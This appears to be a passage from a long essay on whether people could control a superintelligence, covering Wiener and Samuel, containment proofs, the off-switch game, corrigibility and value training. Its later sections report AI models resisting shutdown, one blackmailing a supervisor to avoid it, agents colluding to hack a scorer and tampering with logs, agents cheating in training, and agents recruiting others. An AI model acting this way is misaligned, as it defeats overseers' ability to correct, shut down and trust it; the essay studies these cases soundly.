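Sparrow's definition leaves one way for people to live with a superintelligence and stay free. He accepts that democratic laws don't enslave citizens, because citizens can contest them. Similarly, the system in the data centre would be closer to a civil servant than to a master, however clever it was, if it had to give reasons for every decision that affected the town, a human court could overrule it, and the townspeople could cut its power if it disobeyed.

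This objection denies only the third premise, so its success depends on whether people could enforce the rules against something much cleverer than they are. If a rival AI system did the enforcing, people would be at its mercy unless they could control it. Two rival systems might be safer than a single dominant one, but only until they agreed to stop competing.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through companies with human owners, and says that many kinds of disempowerment will need political remedies. That is reasonable while governments still answer to voters and can make companies obey. But a town that could no longer run its waterworks without the system might win its case and then decide not to enforce the judgment.

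## Whether people could control a more intelligent system in principle

A court order against the data centre would have an effect only if people could control a system more intelligent than themselves. Two pioneers of computing disagreed about whether such control was possible in the journal *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that learned to play draughts.

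### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. People who believed this assumed they could always correct a machine, so they dismissed Butler's prediction that machines might take control.

Draughts programs were Wiener's main counterexample. They chose moves by adding up weighted factors, such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely the pieces could move. They periodically reviewed past games and changed the weights to match the games that had been won. After 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat their programmers, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

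Wiener thought a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people, because it might be faster. People might understand everything it did, but only long after it had finished. Suppose the system in the data centre adjusts the town's power grid a thousand times a second, and an engineer needs ten minutes to understand one adjustment. In those ten minutes the system makes 600,000 more. The engineer has a switch that works but doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which people with healthy muscles cannot stand because they cannot feel the position of their limbs.

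He concluded that if people cannot intervene in time, they must be quite sure that the purpose they give a machine is the one they want. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner by making bottles he can't sell, before he learned he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

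The conclusion holds only if the machine doesn't wait for people. The owner could make the factory stop after every thousand bottles until he approved the next batch. This would restore his control but slow production, which he might not accept if his competitors' factories ran without stopping. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener described the danger as essentially "intellectual laziness", because people dazzled by machines did not work out what they could safely leave to the machines.

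Wiener also compared the problem to slavery, with people as the masters. A slave-owner wants slaves who are subservient and intelligent enough to be useful, but Wiener believed that no slave could be both completely intelligent and completely subservient. He supposed that clever Greek slaves had often dominated their less intelligent Roman owners.

A human slave has wishes of his own, but a very intelligent machine might want only to serve if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, which weakens the comparison between them. But an owner who cannot judge his slave's advice has to follow it or do without it, even if the slave is loyal, and people with a superintelligent adviser would be in the same position.

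### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In an extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, malfunctions aside, it puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, newspapers covered both men, and one reported that IBM's experts saw no threat of machines taking over.

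Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) commented on a paper Wiener wrote in about 1952, when Wiener still believed that machines had no independent will and were dangerous only as embodiments of human stupidity. Samuel thought this was still true, although computers had since improved far more than Wiener could have foreseen. He called Wiener's later warnings an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears "largely unjustified".

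Even if Samuel is right that machines have no will, he could still be wrong about the danger. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off. This resistance is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense because it follows from the goal the programmer chose, but the programmer never wanted it.

Samuel's claim that a machine cannot do anything until someone has told it how to proceed also fits today's systems poorly. His draughts program adjusted its own weights, but people had chosen the factors to be weighted. In a language model, training produces both the factors and the weights. People still choose the data and the training method, so in a sense everything the model does comes from them, but they cannot tell from those choices what it will do.

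### Later versions of the two positions

Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, say that Wiener stated the problem clearly but that nobody has solved it. They think the danger comes from using something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, and does not depend on a machine spontaneously turning malevolent. Alignment researchers try to give machines the right purpose, as Wiener demanded. His argument about speed also applies to attempts to monitor AI systems and make them pause for approval.

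LeCun, Zador and Pinker are closer to Samuel, because they expect a machine to seek dominance only if somebody gives it that drive. Samuel could have accepted Wiener's remark, quoted in the introduction to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, that a machine's danger to society comes from "what man makes of it".

Not everyone who holds these views got them from Wiener or Samuel. Muehlhauser (2012) compiled a timeline of ideas about AI risk and found that they developed gradually over decades as people passed them on.

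Turing raised the question nine years before the exchange in *Science*. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*, he expected thinking machines to quickly surpass people and eventually take control. In another BBC talk that year, he suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that even then humanity should feel greatly humbled.

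I. J. Good, who worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, believed that machines designing better machines would lead either to utopia or to human extermination. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the important thing was to give these machines "the aim of serving human beings". In his most famous sentence, Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people usually leave out this condition.

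That condition is circular, because a hostile machine could give instructions that didn't work, and people would need some other way to tell whether theirs was docile. By 1998, Good suspected that such a machine would bring extinction, because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over. He compared people to lemmings. Rendall and colleagues similarly fear that the United States and China would each neglect safety to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, people could fail to control a superintelligence even if control were technically possible.

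### A proof that nobody can detect all harmful programs

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, argues mathematically that people cannot perfectly contain a superintelligent system, that is, keep it from affecting the world except in permitted ways. To do so, they would need to know in advance whether its next action would harm anyone, and no program can work this out in every case.

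The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will finish or run for ever. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input.

His argument supposes that such a tester exists. Someone could then write a contrary program that reads another program's code and uses the tester to check whether that program would halt if it were given its own code. The contrary program runs for ever if the answer is yes and halts if the answer is no. When it is given its own code, it halts exactly when the tester's answer is that it won't, so the tester is wrong in at least one case.

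Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would also be a perfect tester of halting:

1. Suppose there is a program called *Harm* that reads any program and its input and always correctly answers whether running it would harm people.
2. Choose any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, without affecting anything outside the computer, and then does something harmful.
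3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if *T* halts.
4. Ask *Harm* about the new program. If it answers yes, *T* halts. If it answers no, *T* runs for ever.
5. *Harm* has now solved the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So *Harm* cannot exist.

For example, *T* might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and the new program might cut off the town's water once *T* finds one. The town would lose its water only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have been trying for centuries to find out whether one does.

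The argument applies to a superintelligence because it could run any program, so a perfect detector would have to handle all of them. Alfonseca and colleagues add that people might not know when they had built a superintelligence, because no general procedure can decide whether a program is one.

### What engineers could do despite the proof

The proof is sound, but it applies equally to software that nobody worries about. The mathematician Henry Rice showed in 1953 that no general procedure can answer nontrivial questions about what programs compute. For example, no program can tell, for every other program, whether that program will ever print the letter *q*, but people can still easily write programs that print letters.

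Engineers only need to check the program they intend to run, so they don't need a detector that works on every program. They can also write that program in a way that makes it easier to check. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The code was about 8,700 lines long and the work took roughly 20 person-years. An AI model with billions of weights is far larger, and nobody has written a specification of everything it should do.

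A cautious detector could also answer "don't know", and people could refuse to run any program it had not proved harmless. Suppose the system in the data centre proposes 1,000 programs, of which 900 are harmless, and the detector can prove this for only 300. People run those 300 and refuse the rest, so they avoid all 100 harmful programs but also lose 600 harmless ones. This kind of safety is mathematically possible, but people lose more harmless programs the more often the detector fails to reach an answer. A company with less cautious rivals might be unwilling to accept that loss.

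Whether a program will do harm is undecidable only if there is no limit on how long it may run. A perfect simulation of its first billion steps would show whether it does harm in those steps. Real computers also have finite memory, so in theory someone could detect an endless loop by waiting for the machine to return to an earlier state. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, so the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe.

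Predicting what a program will do to the world outside the computer is the harder problem. A perfect simulation of the grid controller would have to include the town and everyone in it. People would also have to define harm precisely, whereas the proof assumes that everyone knows what it is. These difficulties would remain even if Turing had been wrong about halting, and they are a much better reason than the proof for doubting that anyone could verify a superintelligence.

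Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggest a partial solution in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). A superintelligence would have to supply a mathematical proof that each program it wanted to run was safe, and a short program that people understood would check the proof. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, so people could check proofs they could never have found themselves. Similarly, it takes a while to work out by hand which two numbers multiply to make 8,051, but only a moment to confirm that 83 times 97 does. But the proof would cover only the definition of safety that people had written down, so Wiener's problem of choosing the right purpose would remain.

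### Yampolskiy's wider claim

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who co-wrote the 2015 survey of responses to AI risk, believes that no method could fully control a superintelligence. He argues this in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and in the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024).

Yampolskiy illustrates the methods of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. An aligned car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next one. Under delegated control, the car doesn't wait for instructions and takes the passenger to a gym because it thinks exercise would do them good. The more the car relies on its own judgment, the safer it may be and the less control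 the passenger has. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement gives people both complete safety and complete control.

Taxi passengers accept that they don't fully control the driver. They can do this safely because the driver is not much more powerful than they are, and they can complain to someone afterwards. But even a small loss of control over a superintelligence might be permanent.

Yampolskiy also offers a paradox in which someone orders an obedient AI to disobey. If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has obeyed. The paradox shows that no system can obey every possible order. This is equally true of people, and a system that ignored contradictory orders would still be controllable for practical purposes.

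His argument from unpredictability is more serious. Nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent system will do. Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015) quotes Nate Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on a related problem for systems that improve themselves. If such a system could predict its successors' actions in detail, "it would already be as smart as them", so Soares concluded that it must reason about them in abstract terms.

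People might be able to control a more intelligent system if they could build limits it could not break. A beginner cannot predict a chess champion's moves but can predict that the champion will win and will move the bishops only diagonally. The rules of chess guarantee the second prediction, however good the player is. Unbreakable limits would make some of a superintelligence's behaviour predictable in the same way. But nobody knows every action that is possible in the physical world, so a limit that seems unbreakable may have a gap.

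Yampolskiy also argues that control would have to last for ever. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control permanently, people would have a 37 per cent chance of still being in control after a century (0.99 to the power of 100), and over a long enough period they would almost certainly lose it. But if the risk started at 1 per cent a year and halved every decade, the chance of keeping control for ever would be about 82 per cent. Permanent control therefore doesn't require perfect safety, but safety would have to keep improving at least as fast as new dangers appear.

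Yampolskiy adds that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable, so those who want to build a superintelligence should have to prove that it is. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to build, but the lack of a proof that control is possible doesn't establish his stronger claim that it is impossible.

### What surveys of researchers have found

Survey results depend heavily on the question. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5 per cent chose "more than 25 years" and 25 per cent chose "never". Etzioni took this as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat, and Dafoe and Russell wrote their article in reply. His question was about timing, and someone who expected superintelligence in 30 years could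 still think it very dangerous.

AI Impacts, the research group whose 2023 survey produced the 2047 forecast, also asked researchers about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The researchers had all published at leading AI conferences, and different groups of them received different versions of the question.

| Possible cause and period | Median probability | Mean probability |
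|---|---|---|
| Future advances in AI, no time limit | 5 per cent | 16 per cent |
| People's inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Future advances in AI, within 100 years | 5 per cent | 14 per cent |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way that advances in AI could cause a disaster, so the second figure in each column should be no higher than the first. The difference may be chance, since different people answered each version, or the mention of control may have made a disaster easier to imagine. The answers are better treated as signs of researchers' worry than as measured probabilities. They also don't show how many researchers expect people to end up as forced workers, because "disempowerment" covers several outcomes.

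Wording affected the forecasts of timing even more. The forecast of an even chance by 2047 was for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every occupation, the date moved to 2116, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks. About 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who already had strong views on AI may have been more likely to answer.

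The same survey has some bearing on Wiener's worry about speed. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the participants thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics they cite reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production, which would give people more time to react.

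Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that experts are still split as Wiener and Samuel were. The 111 AI experts it surveyed fell into two main groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Most (78 per cent) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the main argument that AI would seek power, so many experts were unfamiliar with the argument rather than unconvinced by it.

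### The 2026 safety report and the 2025 statement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, does not estimate the probability of losing control of AI. It finds that experts disagree widely. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences could include human extinction. The report judges that AI systems in early 2026 did not yet have the abilities needed for such scenarios, but it leaves open whether people could control a superintelligence.

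In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Many prominent scientists signed it, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with more than 100,000 other people. The statement went further than the calls in 2026 to slow development.

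Anyone could sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show what share of scientists agree. Because the statement sets a condition for lifting the ban, signatories had to believe only that nobody had yet shown how to control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy goes further and believes that control is impossible. Scientists might struggle to reach a consensus about a machine that doesn't exist, so people who want superintelligence soon could object that the condition amounts to a permanent ban.

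### The dissenters' reasons

Richard Loosemore, an early critic quoted by Nautilus, dismissed the doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent. He thought an AI of the kind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute feared would be too unstable ever to become dangerously intelligent. He also compared AI in 2015 to aviation in the days of flapping wings. AI has since advanced too far for that comparison to justify putting off the question of control.

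Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should pay less attention to how intelligent a system is and more to how much power they give it. A very clever system can do little harm if it has few permissions, other software monitors it and it fails safely. They expect businesses to keep AI under control because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth using. This argument is convincing for mistakes that customers notice, but less reassuring about a system that works well for years while people give it control of the waterworks and the power grid.

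Hinton doubted that people could keep a superintelligence submissive. He said that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, and he proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts, so that it would care about people even when it had the power to ignore them. In August 2025 LeCun responded by suggesting that AI systems be designed so that they can act only towards goals that people set, within fixed limits that include submission to humans and empathy.

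## How alignment is meant to prevent this, and how well it has worked

Hinton and LeCun both proposed forms of alignment. A system that cared about people or submitted to them would not seek control over them, so one of the conditions for coerced labour would not be met. If the system in the data centre wanted the townspeople to live well, it would have no reason to starve its electricians into working, and if it accepted correction, they could stop it when it treated them badly. Neither solution requires people to be cleverer than the system, so in principle both would work however capable it became.

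A system that cared about people only slightly might still exploit them. In an earlier example, a patient system gained 160 more by seizing people's land than by taxing them. If the townspeople would lose 1,000 from the seizure, and the system gives their losses a fifth of the weight of its own gains, it counts the harm as 200. That is more than 160, so it does not seize the land. A more capable system that could gain 1,600 from the same land would seize it. Concern for people therefore protects them however capable the system is only if no gain can outweigh that concern, or if the system wants only what is good for them.

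### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for a reason a robot would leave its off switch alone. One of them was Stuart Russell, who gave the example of a coffee-fetching robot that disables its switch. The robot in the game wants whatever a particular person wants, but it isn't sure what that is. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and let them decide whether to switch it off.

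Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, who knows which it is. The robot's average results are:

- acting at once: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0
- switching itself off: 0
- waiting for the person to decide: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The robot does best by waiting, because the person will stop its plan only if the plan is bad. It keeps the switch because it can learn about its own goal from the person's choice, and it has no survival instinct that would make it resist. If the switch worked at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting.

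The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Let *p* be the robot's estimate of the chance that the plan is good, and *e* the chance that the person makes the wrong choice. Then:

acting at once = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

waiting = 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10(*p* − *e*)

If the robot thinks the plan is more likely good than bad, waiting is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the robot defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

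| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who never errs | Waiting for a person who errs 20 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 70 per cent | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 90 per cent | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99 per cent | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

In the last two rows, the robot would do better to disable the switch than to wait for the fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with average *μ* and variance *σ*²:

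incentive to wait = *σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *C*

*R* measures how much the person's willingness to allow a plan increases with the plan's value, and *C* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot is more willing to wait when it is uncertain and less willing when the person is unreliable.

Their example of a justified refusal is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows where to go and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. A superintelligence might likewise regard most adults as too poor at judging its actions to be given one.

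Designers can't solve this just by keeping the system unsure, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is useless. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot too certain to defer and one too uncertain to be efficient. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from, and a superintelligence would have very many. They also acknowledge that the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what people want, and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

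The game also assumes that the robot already wants what is good for the person. A robot that wanted only paperclips would learn nothing about paperclips from a person's decision to switch it off, so it would have no reason to wait for that decision. The game therefore shows how people might correct a well-meaning system that is mistaken, but they would need another method for a system with the wrong goal.

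### Accepting correction with the wrong goal

Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and it is meant to work even when the system's other goals are wrong. Nate Soares and colleagues defined it in 2015. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four things they required of a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
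2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

Even the first is difficult to achieve by adjusting a system's goals. Suppose earning $5 and shutting down tonight would satisfy a system's goals exactly as well as earning $8 and shutting down tomorrow. Raising tomorrow's earnings to $9 would give the system a reason to resist shutdown tonight, while raising tonight's to $6 instead would give it a reason to get itself switched off. Designers would have to keep the two options exactly balanced in every situation the system met.

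Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes an agent that has no preference between running for a short time and a long time, whatever happens in either. It has preferences only between runs of the same length. He compares it to someone who has no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with chips to plain mint. These tastes are not strange, but no set of scores can represent them, because pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, which need different scores.

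Suppose an agent of this kind cares only about paperclips. It can make 10 today and another 10 tomorrow if it is still running. There is a 90 per cent chance that people will switch it off tonight. It could cut that chance to 10 per cent by spending part of today disabling the switch, but it would then make only 9 paperclips today.

| Choice | Total if switched off tonight | Total if still running tomorrow | Average total |
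|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| Disable the switch | 9 | 19 | 18 |

An agent that maximised the average would disable the switch. Thornley's agent compares the choices separately for each length of run, and it leaves the switch alone because that gives it one more paperclip at either length. It can predict that disabling the switch would let it run for longer, but it won't give up a paperclip for that. Thornley argues that resisting shutdown nearly always takes time or energy that could go towards the agent's goal.

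Trainers would produce this indifference by giving an agent less reward each time it chooses the same run length again, without letting it remember its earlier choices. The agent then learns to pick a length at random and do as well as it can within that length. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues did this in 2026 with simple agents that collect coins on a grid, and that the agents came close to ideal behaviour.

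Under this proposal, an agent's indifference to being switched off can make it reckless. Thornley gives the example of an agent that makes money for its user and can either work for $1 or steal $2. Theft will almost certainly get it switched off, while honest work will almost certainly leave it running to earn another $100. The agent steals because $2 is more than $1 whether or not it is switched off afterwards. Thornley replies that people can then switch it off and retrain it to avoid theft, so only its indifference to shutdown has to be right at the first attempt. That is an advantage, but it doesn't help if people can't undo the first reckless act, such as poisoning a town's reservoir. Such an agent could also force people to work until somebody switched it off.

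Thorstad objects to how much Thornley's agent gives up. Given a choice between a short run with 1 coin and a long run with 100, an ordinary agent would collect 100 and Thornley's would average about 50. The loss has no upper limit, because the long run could have any number of coins. This loss may matter less in practice than on the grid, since people who want a system to run for longer can leave it on.

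Thorstad also doubts that such special designs are needed, because a request to stop is evidence that something is wrong. A system that cared about human preferences would take the request into account, much as his dog drops something disgusting when told to, even though it would rather eat it. He adds that the dog doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him. However, developers have only months to give a new model the restraint that breeders took thousands of years to produce in dogs.

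### How developers train values into models

A language model first learns to predict text, which teaches it a great deal about what people value without making it act on those values. Developers then shape its conduct. The details differ between companies and are partly secret, but in outline the leading developers in 2026 do four things:

- They write down how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec.
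- They train the model to imitate examples of good answers.
- They have people, or other models that apply the written principles, compare pairs of answers, and train the model to give the preferred kind more often.
- They reward the model for completing tasks that a program can score, such as fixing faulty software.

A common way to use the comparisons is to give each answer a score *r* and assume that:

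chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that judges will prefer A 88 per cent of the time. Developers fit the scores to the judges' actual choices, then adjust the model so that its answers score higher.

The last kind of training can undermine the others, because a program that checks only the result rewards cheating it can't detect as much as honest work. Training might also reward the wrong thing or teach the wrong lesson, and Thornley warns that a model might start working against its developers partway through training.

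Researchers also disagree about how well training carries over to new situations. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed in 2023 that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals that would have earned full reward in training. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes. Under Krakovna and Kramár's assumption, it could easily steal an albino snake, because it has never encountered one. Thorstad replies that current models learn what theft is and apply the idea to snakes of any colour.

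### Evidence that training works

Anthropic published a large test of this kind of training in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with harmful requests, and had AI agents do the work of alignment researchers. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open-weight model that showed it.

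Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents saw their scores on three to five tests but not the test questions, and the researchers kept a further test hidden. The agents could not simply teach the small model to copy a stronger one, and a monitor read their code before every run. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one a method closed:

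share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would close three-quarters of the gap. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a single test with no improvement gave a method a score of zero overall.

The best methods improved the models on all ten hidden tests, and the improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods also mostly reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations, which neither the agents nor the researchers had used to choose the methods. These results support Thorstad's view that good conduct can carry over to new situations. But when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over.

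The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight researchers with AI safety experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. The comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their methods and the researchers could not. The 85 per cent was also the best result from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck.

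All ten of the winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's other abilities, but their check could miss a fall of that size. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same training in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

The study's main limit is that it covered only failures researchers already know how to measure. The model trained not to seek power had 3 billion parameters, and the tests included choices in text adventure games. Training clearly changed the model's choices, but a model that size could not have taken control of anything. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements would survive long training on other tasks, where models can gain the most by cheating.

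### Models that ignored a shutdown warning

Larger models have sometimes resisted being switched off in tests. In a 2026 study that Thorstad examines, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and kept answering in 88 to 95 per cent of trials.

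An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the instruction told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else, it still resisted in 2 per cent of trials. Thorstad points out that most of the thirteen models rarely resisted and that no one would have been harmed in the test. He is right that this is poor evidence that a model would resist shutdown in order to cause a catastrophe, but it is better evidence that developers had not trained models to accept shutdown reliably, since Grok 4 did not always comply even with the stronger instruction.

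In a 2025 test, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

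The agents were taking a computer security test, and OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. They began looking for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined it because they thought it would help the others cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

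The agents knew the rules they were breaking, so this was a failure of value training rather than of understanding. However, the investigation was short, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published account. The investigators state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

Anthropic's models had also broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Anthropic could not identify a single cause, and acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. This matters more than the number of break-ins, because developers rely on those checks to tell whether training has worked. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including one that gives the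 model a task with no permitted solution.

OpenAI had already paused some of its training after such incidents when, in September, it shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters report, says it did so because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. The account is second-hand and gives no failure rate. If it is accurate, training had failed to make OpenAI's newest model respect its limits, but testing caught the problem before the model was released to the public.

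### A wish for power or a task taken too far

The evidence from Hugging Face mainly suggests that the agents took a task too far. They were trying to get a passing score, and Wijk and colleagues do not describe any attempt to gain lasting control over OpenAI or anyone else. The agents also did things that an agent would not do if it valued its own survival or power above everything. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and several crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the group.

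The shutdown tests fit this reading too. Researchers at Google DeepMind told three of the models how to comply with a shutdown request, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the models. An agent that wanted to survive should have resisted harder when it learned that it was about to be wiped.

The agents' written reasoning is part of the evidence about their motives at Hugging Face, but such reasoning can mislead. At least a fifth of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied were interested in tampering with the records of their actions. However, they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people, and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. This makes the reasoning more believable but doesn't prove it was complete.

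A narrow motive is only partly reassuring, because Omohundro's chess robot also had no goal except winning. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active during the main part of the attack quickly joined it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in all, so only a small minority took part, but that may be only because most never found the others.

In the same incident, AI agents also got other agents to work for them. One agent assigned hundreds of jobs, and some of the agents it directed became recruiters. They looked for agents with little time left on their own tasks and pressed them to spend it on risky experiments for the group. The recruiters used argument and pressure rather than punishment, and the recruits were AI agents, so the incident is weak evidence of how such a system would treat people. But it suggests that a system could start using others as labour without wanting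 to rule.

### Whether alignment would survive copying

An exact copy of a model has the same weights, so it has whatever values training gave the original. Thornley uses this to argue that if an agent has no preference about how long it runs, any copies it makes to get more done won't have one either. Changing the weights so that a copy resisted shutdown but remained just as capable would be much harder than copying them exactly, and people could watch for attempts to do it.

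But a system that spreads sometimes installs a different model rather than copying itself. In Palisade's experiment, Claude installed Qwen, so the new copies had Qwen's values, no matter how carefully Anthropic had trained Claude.

Exact copies can also behave differently in a group. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone. At Hugging Face, agents that found the shared message board soon adopted new aims.

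Failures that are rare in one copy of a model would become common across a large number of copies. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance each day of doing something dangerous, a single copy would probably run for centuries without doing so, but among a million copies acting independently, there would be a 63 per cent chance each day that at least one did. If the failure came from a flaw they all shared, many might fail at once, and none of them could be relied on to stop the others.

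### Whether alignment would survive redesign

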